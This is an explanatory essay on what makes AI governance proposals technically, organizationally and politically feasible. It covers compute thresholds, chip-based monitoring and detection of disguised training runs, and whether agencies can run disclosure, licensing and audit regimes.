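# Technical, organizational and political feasibility of AI governance proposals, and how they are confused

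## What it means to call an AI governance proposal feasible

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most proposals in the field eventually meet the objection that they are not feasible, but people mean different things by this. An engineer may mean that a device does not work, a civil servant that no agency could run the scheme, and a legislator that it will never get the votes. These are separate claims, and good evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

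The proposals fall into a few families, of which reporting rules are the mildest. These rules require developers to tell the public or a government about their frontier models (the most capable models of their day) and the large training runs that produce them. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a law of this kind, in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how the state implements it to matter well beyond California. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws. All three states concentrate on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

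Licensing goes further, since a developer needs permission before training or releasing a model. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that comes close to licensing (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In an audit, an outside examiner inspects the company. A draft bill of June 2026 would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its sponsors in the House are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that the bill does too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

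Chip controls apply to the specialised processors that AI developers need. A government may restrict who can buy them, as the United States has done with exports to China since 2022, or require features in the chip itself, such as a way to report its location. The most ambitious proposals are international limits, under which states would agree to cap the size or speed of AI development and accept verification, meaning checks on whether each state or firm complies.

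Nearly all of these involve computing power, or "compute", in some way. A large model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and algorithms, and people can change employers. Computing hardware is bulky and can be counted. A few firms design the leading chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest layers, so a government has only a few places where it needs to act. Compute can also be measured, which lets a law use it as a threshold. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to reach the SB 53 threshold. A developer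 with 30,000 of them would need a little over three months, and the chips alone would draw about 21 megawatts. A training run that large would be hard to hide and very unlikely to happen by accident.

Compute is a flawed basis for governing AI because it measures size, while the concern is what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

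### Three questions

Here, a proposal's mechanism is the device, procedure or rule through which it would work, such as a chip that reports its location or a licence for large training runs. Three questions arise about any proposal.

A proposal is technically feasible if engineers can make its mechanism do a stated job, against a stated adversary, at a stated cost and scale, by a stated date. Each of these conditions matters. For example, a seal that stops a curious technician may barely delay a national intelligence service.

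A proposal is organizationally feasible if identifiable agencies and firms have, or could acquire in time, the staff, skill, authority, information and procedures to operate the mechanism it proposes.

Would it be adopted? Political feasibility is whether the governments and firms whose consent the proposal needs would adopt the mechanism and keep it in force. (Some people add economic or legal feasibility as further kinds, though much of what they have in mind falls under cost, authority or consent.)

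A proposal can be technically feasible without being organizationally or politically feasible. Suppose a treaty required a sealed electricity meter on every server rack in every large data centre in the world from next January. The meters would send live readings to an international inspectorate, whose staff would arrive within a day of any suspicious reading. Engineers could build the meters from parts already on sale. But the inspectorate does not exist and could not hire and train thousands of people by January, and the US and Chinese governments seem unlikely to let foreign officials into their most sensitive computing sites at a day's notice.

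A licensing office could let developers release a model only if testing software has certified that the model will never help with a crime, whatever anyone types into it. The office's staff would only have to check a signature, file the certificate and post the licence, much as a vehicle registry does. But nobody knows how to write the testing software. An accurate version would reject every model now on the market, so the rule would amount to a general ban that neither the firms nor the legislature would accept.

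A proposal can also win political support when it is technically and organizationally infeasible, so that support is not evidence that it can be carried out. Imagine a bill requiring every AI chip sold after next spring to switch itself off when someone uses it to write malicious software, with an office of twelve people to investigate each shutdown worldwide. The bill passes unanimously and nobody ever moves to repeal it, because voters like the idea, no legislator wants to side with criminals, and the chipmakers have worked out that the law will never bind them. A chip performs arithmetic, and the arithmetic looks the same whether someone is writing an attack or a test for one. Even if a chip could tell them apart, twelve people could not investigate all the shutdowns.

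Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, makes a similar division in political philosophy, distinguishing whether a group decides to act, whether it acts, and whether the action has the desired effect. Workers who want a raise must form the intention to strike, keep the strike going, and get the concession from management. They may face different obstacles at different stages, since one worker may be a poor negotiator and another may be tempted to let colleagues do the striking. Adoption, operation and a working mechanism match Gilabert's stages fairly well. The fit is loose at the last stage, because a mechanism can work exactly as designed and still fail to make anyone safer.

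### Unable or unwilling

A firm's objections can be hard to classify as organizational or political, because a proposal often needs the firm both to operate part of the mechanism and to consent to the proposal. When its lawyers say "we cannot comply", they may mean that the firm is unable to comply, which is an organizational problem, or that it is unwilling, which is a political one.

Suppose a chipmaker must report every quarter where each of its exported processors is. If it sells through distributors and has no record of the final buyers, the obstacle is organizational. If it has the records but lobbies against the rule or sues because it expects to lose customers, the obstacle is political. The firm is unable to comply if it would miss the deadline even after management ordered a serious and sustained attempt, and unwilling if such an attempt would succeed but management has not ordered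 one.

Unwillingness can turn into inability. A developer that dislikes a reporting rule may decline to hire anyone to keep training logs, and a year later it has no logs to hand over. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) discusses a case from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong with the same structure. Adams promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a film at five in a cinema 65 minutes away, which makes the promise impossible to keep. It seems far too generous to say that Adams is therefore blameless. Brennan and Southwood respond by separating what an agent ought to do from the attitudes the agent ought to have towards what it does, and they hold that feasibility limits the former much more tightly than the latter. Adams may still be right to feel guilty, even though getting there by six is now impossible.

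A similar separation helps with the missing logs. An assessor should say what date a claim about feasibility applies to. In January the firm could have kept logs but did not want to, and by December it could not produce them. The December obstacle is organizational, and a regulator who plans as though the logs existed will fail. Whether to fine the firm is a separate question from whether the plan is feasible.

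### The form of a feasibility claim

The test of asking what would happen if an agent tried comes from a small philosophical literature on what "feasible" means, which has grown up since 2007. Philosophers often use "political feasibility" to mean the feasibility of political proposals in general, including obstacles of every kind. Erman notes in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?* that the phrase sometimes covers all practical constraints and sometimes names one constraint alongside economic or psychological ones, and thinks that both uses hide what is distinctive about politics. The narrow meaning given above, that a proposal can be adopted and stay in force, is closer to how people in government use the phrase.

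What the philosophers broadly agree on is that feasibility is a relation. A proposal does not have it in the way a stone has weight. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, builds the relation up from a vineyard whose grapes someone must pick. To say that the picking is feasible is to say that somebody can do it, so the claim needs an agent. One person in the vineyard cannot pick everything before the grapes rot, while a fruit-pickers' union can, so it matters which agent. The union must have some action open to it that could get the grapes picked. And because grapes rot, the claim needs a date. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, uses nearly the same list of parts: an agent, an action, the state of affairs it brings about, a context and a time. Put together, a complete claim reads:

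*It is feasible for agent X, by action A, to bring about outcome O, in context Z, by time T.*

The agent X may be a person, a firm or a government. Brennan and Southwood's examples include Wal-Mart and the Australian government. The description of the outcome O should specify how long it must last, because people seldom want an outcome that collapses at once. Lawford-Smith treats this stability as part of feasibility, and it is why political feasibility includes keeping a rule in force. For example, if the next Congress repeals a licensing law, its sponsors probably haven't achieved the outcome they wanted, even though the law passed.

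Z is everything the speaker takes as given, and it accounts for most of the variation in what "feasible" means. *The Concept of Feasibility* argues that the word has no single meaning until someone says which facts to hold fixed. Participatory democracy is quite plausibly infeasible given present voters, parties and electoral rules, but feasible given only the laws of physics. Many ordinary readings lie between these two, so the sensible reply to "Is it feasible?" is to ask what the speaker is holding fixed. Similarly, an audit regime may be infeasible with the examiners now in government service but easily feasible if government is allowed to pay what the AI companies pay.

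### Constraints, probability and trying

One influential account of what makes a complete feasibility claim true starts by distinguishing hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint is a limit that no agent can overcome, such as a law of logic or physics. A soft constraint, such as a budget, a habit or an opposing majority, makes an outcome less likely but can change.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, an article of 2012, propose two tests. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, reproduces them both. The binary test is a filter: it is feasible for X to do A and so bring about O in Z only if this is compatible with every hard constraint. The scalar test ranks what gets through: one outcome is more feasible for its agent than another is for its own agent when, given the soft constraints, the first agent would more probably succeed if it tried. Lawford-Smith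 puts the two ideas into symbols, with P(O | A) for the probability of the outcome given the action:

- Binary: O is feasible if and only if some agent has an action A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- Scalar: the feasibility of O equals P(O | A\*), where A\* is the available action that gives O its best chance.

The binary test rules out very few proposals. A rule would fail it by requiring software that decides, for any program, whether that program will ever delete a file, because Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can do this. A rule that let the software cover only certain programs, or sometimes answer "don't know", would avoid this logical obstacle. Lawford-Smith expects few political theories to violate a timeless law of this kind. Nearly every AI governance proposal worth arguing about therefore passes the test, and the argument is about how feasible the proposal is.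 People who call a treaty "impossible" have usually given reasons for thinking it improbable.

Writers disagree about where hard constraints end. Lawford-Smith's doctoral thesis, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (2010), counts an uninvented technology, or an absolute ceiling on what a country can borrow, as a hard constraint for as long as it lasts. The usage is defensible, but in AI policy it would put the speed of light and this year's appropriation under one label. It is clearer to call such temporary limits soft and specify the date by which a proposal must succeed. If a proposal needs a chip that nobody has invented, success is very improbable by next year and less so within ten years. The missing chip is a soft constraint because somebody may invent it. Time is the easiest part to overlook. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) points out that Gilabert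 and Lawford-Smith left it out of their statement of the scalar test, although their argument needs it. Judgments of feasibility also change with knowledge. In Hamlin's example, early twentieth-century science would have ruled out space flight, though the laws of nature always allowed it.

David Wiens has argued against the distinction itself. As Silva reports the argument, money, institutions, technology and motivation are all finite, so there are hard limits on how much of them anyone can obtain, and goals that are each attainable may not be attainable together. Silva answers that a field can contain some hard limits and many soft ones, and that the resources that matter are those of the agent in question, so a limit for a volunteer group may not be one for Congress. Wiens seems to be right about joint attainment, and Hamlin makes the same point under the name of co-feasibility. An agency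 with forty specialists might be able to run either audits or a licensing desk, but not both. Silva would assess each scheme alone and then combine them, which works as long as the second step isn't skipped.

Brennan and Southwood's older, simpler definition of feasibility is "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying." They reject two alternatives, mere possibility and likelihood. It is possible for a person with no medical training to perform a delicate brain operation by a run of luck, but nobody would call that feasible. A father who is too lazy to get up on Saturday will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game, yet it is feasible for him to go. The definition fits both cases because the father, unlike the amateur surgeon, has a good chance of success if he tries.

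Stemplowska assumes for the sake of argument that a reasonable probability is at least 50 per cent, but is open to another figure. Gilabert would rather have no fixed threshold, since one would put schemes with 55 and 95 per cent chances in the same category when the difference between them may decide which to choose. A low chance of success doesn't rule out trying, either. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt. You would certainly draw, even though the odds are one in 52. Similarly, an estimate that an AI treaty has a one in fifty chance is important, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody should negotiate.

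Rival accounts equate feasibility with what an agent can achieve without undue cost, as people often do in everyday talk. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood objects that an agent may be fully able to take a ruinous course of action, and that it may even be the right one if the alternatives are worse. Southwood also cites work with Matthew Lindauer in which people's reluctance to call a costly option feasible could disappear once the researchers spelled out the costs. If that holds generally, "infeasible" is often short for "too costly", and speakers can be brought to say so. For AI proposals, the remedy is to include the cost in the outcome O. For example, "a tamper-resistant chip" and "a tamper-resistant chip that adds no more than five per cent to the price" are different outcomes.

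The clause about trying has an odd consequence for political feasibility. Suppose X is the US Congress and O is a licensing law. If Congress tried to pass the law, meaning that majorities in both chambers voted for the same text and the president signed it, Congress would succeed. On the conditional account, the law is therefore about as feasible as anything in politics. Silva accepts this result for health care reform. But people who ask whether a bill is politically feasible want to know whether enough legislators would vote for it.

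Lawford-Smith's treatment of motive gets round this. An agent's own reluctance does not count against what is feasible for it, whereas the reluctance of other people is part of the context and counts as a soft constraint. The useful choice of X is therefore somebody who is already trying. For Obernolte and Trahan, the votes of their colleagues belong in Z, and Z was not kind to them: Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. (Whether an agent's own unwillingness should ever count as infeasibility is disputed, and *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* complains that assuming the attempt hides whatever prevents it.)

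A similar problem arises when X is a group. Stemplowska asks whether it is feasible for everyone on earth who can touch their own nose to do so next Tuesday. If they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so the conditional account makes this more feasible than a football team carrying out a planned move, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, it would be easy for all AI developers worldwide to stop their training runs, because each developer need only give an instruction.

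Lawford-Smith answers that a crowd with no procedure for deciding together is not an agent. Southwood thinks this is too quick, since many of the largest political questions are about whether separate parties can be brought to act as one. That is a fair objection to the philosophy, but in practice an assessor can still name an agent that exists, such as one government, list the offers and threats open to it, and include the others' probable replies in Z. Brennan and Southwood also warn that "we" can change from one group to another within a sentence. The "we" in "We could pause AI" can change in this way.

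### What goes missing in a short sentence

Consider the sentence "Licensing large training runs is feasible." It gives an action of a kind and nothing else.

Without X, the listener has to supply the agent. It might be the engineers who would build an operation counter into the chips, the department that would examine applications, or the members of Congress who are trying to pass the law. Evidence that the engineers can do their part will then sound like evidence that the department can do its part. Leaving out O makes the claim ambiguous even when the agent is clear, because "licensing" may mean a measurement that nobody can falsify, an office that decides cases on time, or an enacted statute. Without T, a critic can point out that the counter, the examiners and the majority are all missing this year, while a supporter is thinking of what ten years of work could produce, and both may be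 right. Lawford-Smith observes in the thesis that theorists who argue over whether something is feasible may simply be using the word in different senses, and that they should settle on one before deciding whether they disagree.

Written out in full, with invented details, the sentence about licensing becomes at least these:

- It is feasible for the leading chipmakers, by adding a sealed counter to new processors, to give inspectors a count of operations that an owner cannot alter without leaving traces, even where the owner has the chip in its own building, by the end of 2029.
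- It is feasible for the US Department of Commerce, by recruiting two hundred examiners, to decide every application within sixty days, at present federal salaries, by the end of 2028.
- It is feasible for a licensing bill's sponsors, by offering the industry relief from state laws in exchange, to get the bill through Congress and keep it in force for five years, against the opposition they now face, by the end of 2027.

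## Whether the mechanism can be built

The claim about the chipmakers' sealed counters concerns only engineering. It does not cover who would read the counters or whether Congress would ever require them.

Even as a claim about engineering, "on-chip metering is technically feasible" can't be judged true or false until it specifies the function, the adversary, the cost, the scale and the date. On-chip metering means counting the operations a chip performs. As Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they are there for debugging and firmware can access them. A cloud company that wants to report honestly therefore has a basic form of metering today. But nobody has publicly shown a meter that would be reliable against a government that owns the chips, has a semiconductor laboratory and wants a false count.

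The adversary matters most, because it changes what counts as evidence. One good experiment can measure how well a device works for people who cooperate. A claim that the device works against an adversary also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, so a test can refute it but can't prove it. Cost includes the adversary's spending as well as the regulator's, so a regulator may be able to tolerate a disguise that doubles the price of a training run.

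### Recognising AI training

To enforce a limit on large training runs, an outsider has to know whether a set of chips is training a model or doing something else, such as running a finished model for its users (inference). Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, using indicators such as power draw and network traffic, but adds that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The claim looks sound apart from that gap, but the figure has an odd history.

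Ansari took it from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators. It goes back to *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which was meant to help the managers of a supercomputer at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which consisted of 3,430 labelled jobs, all of them AI training jobs, covering 26 classes of neural network. Weiss and colleagues' software used seven readings from each chip, including temperature, memory use and power but not network traffic, to identify which class of neural network was running. It was right at least 95 per cent of the time.

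The labelled data contained no weather simulations, cryptocurrency mining or inference, so the experiment could not show whether software can tell training from anything else. The 95 per cent figure supports only the claim that software can tell which of 26 kinds of network a cooperating user is training on one particular cluster. That is useful for scheduling jobs but has almost no bearing on a treaty. The policy literature cites the same figure for a different function.

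In their own ratings, Heim and colleagues were more careful and judged each task separately. They thought cloud companies could likely recognise large training runs, but could not check the details of a customer's code or data without seeing them. They also warned that customers could alter their work to avoid some checks, though this would probably reduce performance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed making checks resistant to this kind of gaming as an unsolved problem.

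Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since run the missing tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, reading nine built-in sensors once a second. For five rounds they acted as both evader and detector, inventing disguises and then retraining the software to catch them. The software reached 98.2 per cent accuracy overall. It averaged 95.2 per cent on kinds of disguise that were new to it, which is close to the earlier figure but much stronger evidence. In the last round, the evader could study the previous version of the software, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

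The software also misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training, even when nothing was disguised. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 300 of 10,000 chips doing nothing forbidden. A regulator could reduce these errors by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

All these results assume the readings are genuine. An operator who controls a chip's software could send false readings, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether engineers can build it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping their own current probe around the power cables of a single chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.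 Their software detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule.

Putting a probe on every chip would require many probes, all of which would need guarding. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a single power meter for a whole facility. A large training run alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and the software tracks that rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the software still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, disguised training needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the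 same result. However, the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

An alarm that detects a training run also doesn't measure how much computation the run has used, so it can't show whether the run has passed a threshold like SB 53's. According to Kimpson and colleagues' summary, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, finds that total energy use only weakly limits the possible amount of computation when the operator is hostile.

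*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that checks whether a chip is doing its declared work, rather than looking for training as such. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and the software later flags anything that looks different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and a small model, and the operator did not tailor the disguises for the hidden training to the detector.

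There is good evidence that engineers can recognise training on an instrumented chip most of the time, even when it is disguised in a range of known ways. There is some evidence that hiding it takes a lot of extra resources. A treaty would need inspectors to be able to recognise training across a real data centre with tens of thousands of chips, and this is still unproven. Rahman and Tajdari's tests on real hardware stopped at eight chips working together. Nobody has tested these detectors against a state that has spent years studying them.

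### Twenty mechanisms and their ratings

Training detection is one of 20 mechanisms that Ansari collected from the literature on governing compute. Seven are for monitoring what chips do, six for verifying claims about it, and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, adapted from the readiness levels that engineers use to grade how close an invention is to practical use.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
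|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; software that locates a chip by signal timing |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches inside chips |
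| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign electronically |

Nine of the 20 get two ratings because their feasibility depends on the version. In remote attestation, for example, a chip cryptographically proves its identity and the state of its software to a distant party. Ansari rates this as near-term if it builds on chip features already available to cloud companies, but as requiring R&D if it has to withstand a hostile state with physical possession of the chip.

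Ansari considers three kinds of adversary. Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly attack software. Well-funded groups outside government can buy equipment to attack a chip physically. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it, though doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends making chips tamper-evident rather than perfectly tamper-proof, so that if a state breaks into its own chips, inspectors can see afterwards that it did. A backdoor that a state plants during design or manufacturing is a more serious threat, because it would be in every chip in a production run.

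The mechanisms also suit different settings. Ansari thinks a national regulator can rely largely on what cloud companies already do, such as keeping records and refusing customers. Companies regulating themselves can use some of the same tools, but not those that need legal force or new hardware. Two rival states with an agreement need mechanisms that work without full trust, such as remote attestation and export controls. The most demanding setting is a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate, for which Ansari lists on-chip metering, proof of training, a sealed processor that supervises the AI chip, off-switches, physical inspection, and controls on the supply chain for chipmaking.

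Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. This is true of four of the six on the list. Ansari rates the other two as deployable. Inspectors can already walk around a data centre, and governments already restrict the sale of chipmaking machines. The four immature mechanisms would let a treaty body check compliance with less access to the chips.

The ratings have weaknesses, some of which Ansari acknowledges. They rest on one author's reading of published work, without an expert panel, and secret projects may be further along. They also reflect more than technical feasibility. Ansari rates the remote disabling of chips as requiring R&D "technically" but as speculative "politically", because importing countries would object. Ansari rates export controls as deployable because governments operate them, which is evidence about law and administration more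 than about engineering.

### How long a trustworthy meter would take

On-chip metering matters most for rules with a compute threshold, and Ansari compares three designs for it. The first scatters thousands of security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The second puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the AI chip, which makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third adapts the existing counters. It is the cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent.

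Ansari estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the feature, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips in use have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the firms had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, wide deployment would arrive between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. The date matters because governments can impose such features only while a few firms make all the leading chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036.

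Ansari credits the timetable to a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, does give the figure of 18 months to 4 years, but as an estimate of how long it would take to harden a general security module against tampering. Metering is only one possible use of such a module. Since chips can already count, the figure is best read as the time needed to make a count trustworthy. It also assumes "involved technical effort" from leading firms. The period begins only when those firms start work, and an engineering estimate can't be used to predict when that will be.

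Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough feasibility estimates and development times for a wider set of mechanisms, assuming a well-resourced state as the adversary. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Engineers could probably design and test one version of the supervising processor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Another promising option is to limit the data connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users but too little for the groups to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, given physical access. Ansari calls such limits speculative when they are built into the chip but near-term when they are imposed from outside, so the two assessments are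 closer than their labels suggest. Scher and Thiergart think most of the other mechanisms need years of R&D.

They treat political will and technical immaturity as separate obstacles, assuming strong political support and then identifying the engineering problems that would remain, such as classifying a chip's work when its owner is hostile. They also argue that access can often substitute for technology. CNAS similarly argues that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. An assessor therefore has to know how much access the parties will allow before deciding what the chip must do by itself.

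### If the inspectors must be honest

It is unclear whether a mechanism counts as technically feasible if it works only as long as the inspectors who run it are honest.

Kimpson's detector depends on somebody making a clean recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero. Routine use and a test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the detector raised no alarms on permitted work and still caught the undisguised training. In Kimpson's scenario the operator corrupts the recording, but a bribed inspector could presumably do it more easily.

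There is a good case for calling such a mechanism feasible. The stated adversary is the operator, and the device works against the operator. Whether inspectors take bribes depends on their pay, vetting and supervision, which are the agency's responsibility. A stricter standard would rule out almost everything, since someone has to calibrate every scale and hold the key to every lock. Rahman and Tajdari lean toward this view in discussing the last round of their contest, in which the evader has the regulator's own software. They tested this case, but they call it a disaster scenario for governance and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the software.

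The opposite answer is more persuasive for a treaty between rivals. Each side will suspect that the inspectors are working for the other. A corrupt inspector is then part of the adversary, so a device that a corrupt inspector can defeat doesn't do its stated job. Engineers can also reduce how much trust a mechanism requires. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), a proposal for supervising AI chips with secure hardware, calls for designs that are fully open source and open to audit, so that every party could trust them, and that resist tampering even by states. If a better design can make an inspector's honesty matter less, the dependence on honesty is at least partly a technical defect.

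The disagreement is about which adversaries a mechanism must withstand to count as feasible, and whoever claims it is feasible can name them. "Feasible against a hostile operator, given honest inspectors" is a fair description of Kimpson's detector on one chip. That may be enough for a national regulator with a good record on corruption, but it probably isn't for an agreement between the United States and China, which would require more engineering work. In either case, someone still has to show that an agency could meet the stated condition by keeping its inspectors honest.

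## Whether institutions could operate it

An agency has many jobs that chip designers cannot do for it, such as keeping inspectors honest. Whether it can do them depends in particular on its staff, expertise, legal authority, access to information, procedures, and coordination with other bodies.

Any of the six can fail even if the technology works perfectly. Suppose every large data centre has a tamper-proof counter, and one counter shows a training run passing its licensed limit. The licensing office may have nobody on duty to see the alert. Its staff may lack the expertise to tell whether the run is producing a forbidden model or is a permitted run that crashed and restarted. The office may have no legal authority to stop the run or enter the building. It may not know whose run it is, because a cloud company keeps the customer records confidential. Without a procedure that sets a response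 deadline for the developer and assigns the decision to someone, the model may be on sale before anyone acts. An intelligence agency may also have been watching the developer without telling the licensing office.

Legal authority is easy to overlook because businesses change faster than the rules. A control on shipping chips does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in a third country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, extended its rules to some remote access only on 16 November 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before this rule, even an official who knew about such a rental might have had no clear power to stop it.

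### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audits

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, is the most detailed study of these problems for AI. They examine four common proposals for US regulation and ask whether the executive branch has the capacity to develop and effectively implement each one. They call this "institutional feasibility", which is close to organizational feasibility but leaves out the capacity of firms. They deliberately say little about political feasibility. Most of their figures date from 2023 or earlier.

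Disclosure rules require a company to publish information about its AI. The company does most of the work, but an agency still has to know what to ask for and whether the answers are true. The US government had trouble even disclosing its own use of AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used it, and at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one. Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. Before the order, about 30 Stanford students had needed more than a year to compile a similar list. The agencies needed an agreed definition of AI and people to settle the borderline cases, rather than any new technology.

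Checking disclosures is also difficult. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures with food labels, which US regulators long ago stopped testing at random. In 1994, Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

Under a registration rule, developers file information with the government, and the main obstacles are enforcement and volume. Sponsors of clinical trials already have to enter their results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting rules, although late sponsors risked fines of thousands of dollars a day. Officials avoided punishing anyone. For AI, the number of filings could be very large. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had over 120,000 in 2023, so a rule covering only 1 per cent of them would have produced 1,200 filings from that site alone.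 A high compute threshold would prevent most of these filings at first, though Guha and colleagues expect regulators would have to keep lowering it.

Another question is who should keep the register. Guha and colleagues name eight federal bodies that already regulate some use of AI, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices and the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars. A new AI regulator would have to coordinate with all of them or take over some of their powers.

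Licensing has a working precedent, since the FDA had approved more than 500 AI medical devices by October 2022. But developers update AI systems often, and a licensing office has to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA has begun to approve some future changes in advance. It can do this partly because a medical device has a known purpose, whereas a general-purpose model can have thousands. Reviews are also slow. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, which is longer than some AI developers now take between major models. Reviews typically took 2.8 years around 1990, but researchers suspect that the agency saved time by accepting weaker evidence.

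Audits fail mostly because auditors lack independence or agreed standards. Guha and colleagues think no federal agency has enough staff to run a full auditing programme. That leaves private auditors, and the audited company usually chooses and pays them. In a randomised experiment in India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the company was not paying them. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited what the auditors could examine. Even independent inspectors can be inconsistent. In one study, health inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

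Supervising the auditors helps somewhat. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect financial auditors' work, and several studies find that its inspections improved audits. But the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it inspected from 2022. A similar board for AI auditors might be well worth having and still miss a good deal.

All four proposals need technical experts, but fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government in 2022. This matters more for licensing or audits than for registration, because checking a form seldom requires a doctorate. Nearly all of the obstacles that Guha and colleagues describe are soft constraints, which money, time or a narrower rule could reduce. Their evidence counts most against broad proposals meant to start soon.

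### The European Union's late standards

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and standards take a long time to write. Guha and colleagues give the example of fingerprint matching, which US government researchers began working to automate in 1967. Officials did not collect all ten prints at every US visa office and airport until 2008. The European Union's AI Act depends on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to spell out what its rules mean in practice for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as recruitment, biometric identification and critical infrastructure.

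The standards were not ready in time, so the EU changed the dates when the rules would apply. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to apply six days later. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists the new dates, and itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* gives most of the old ones.

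| Duty | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
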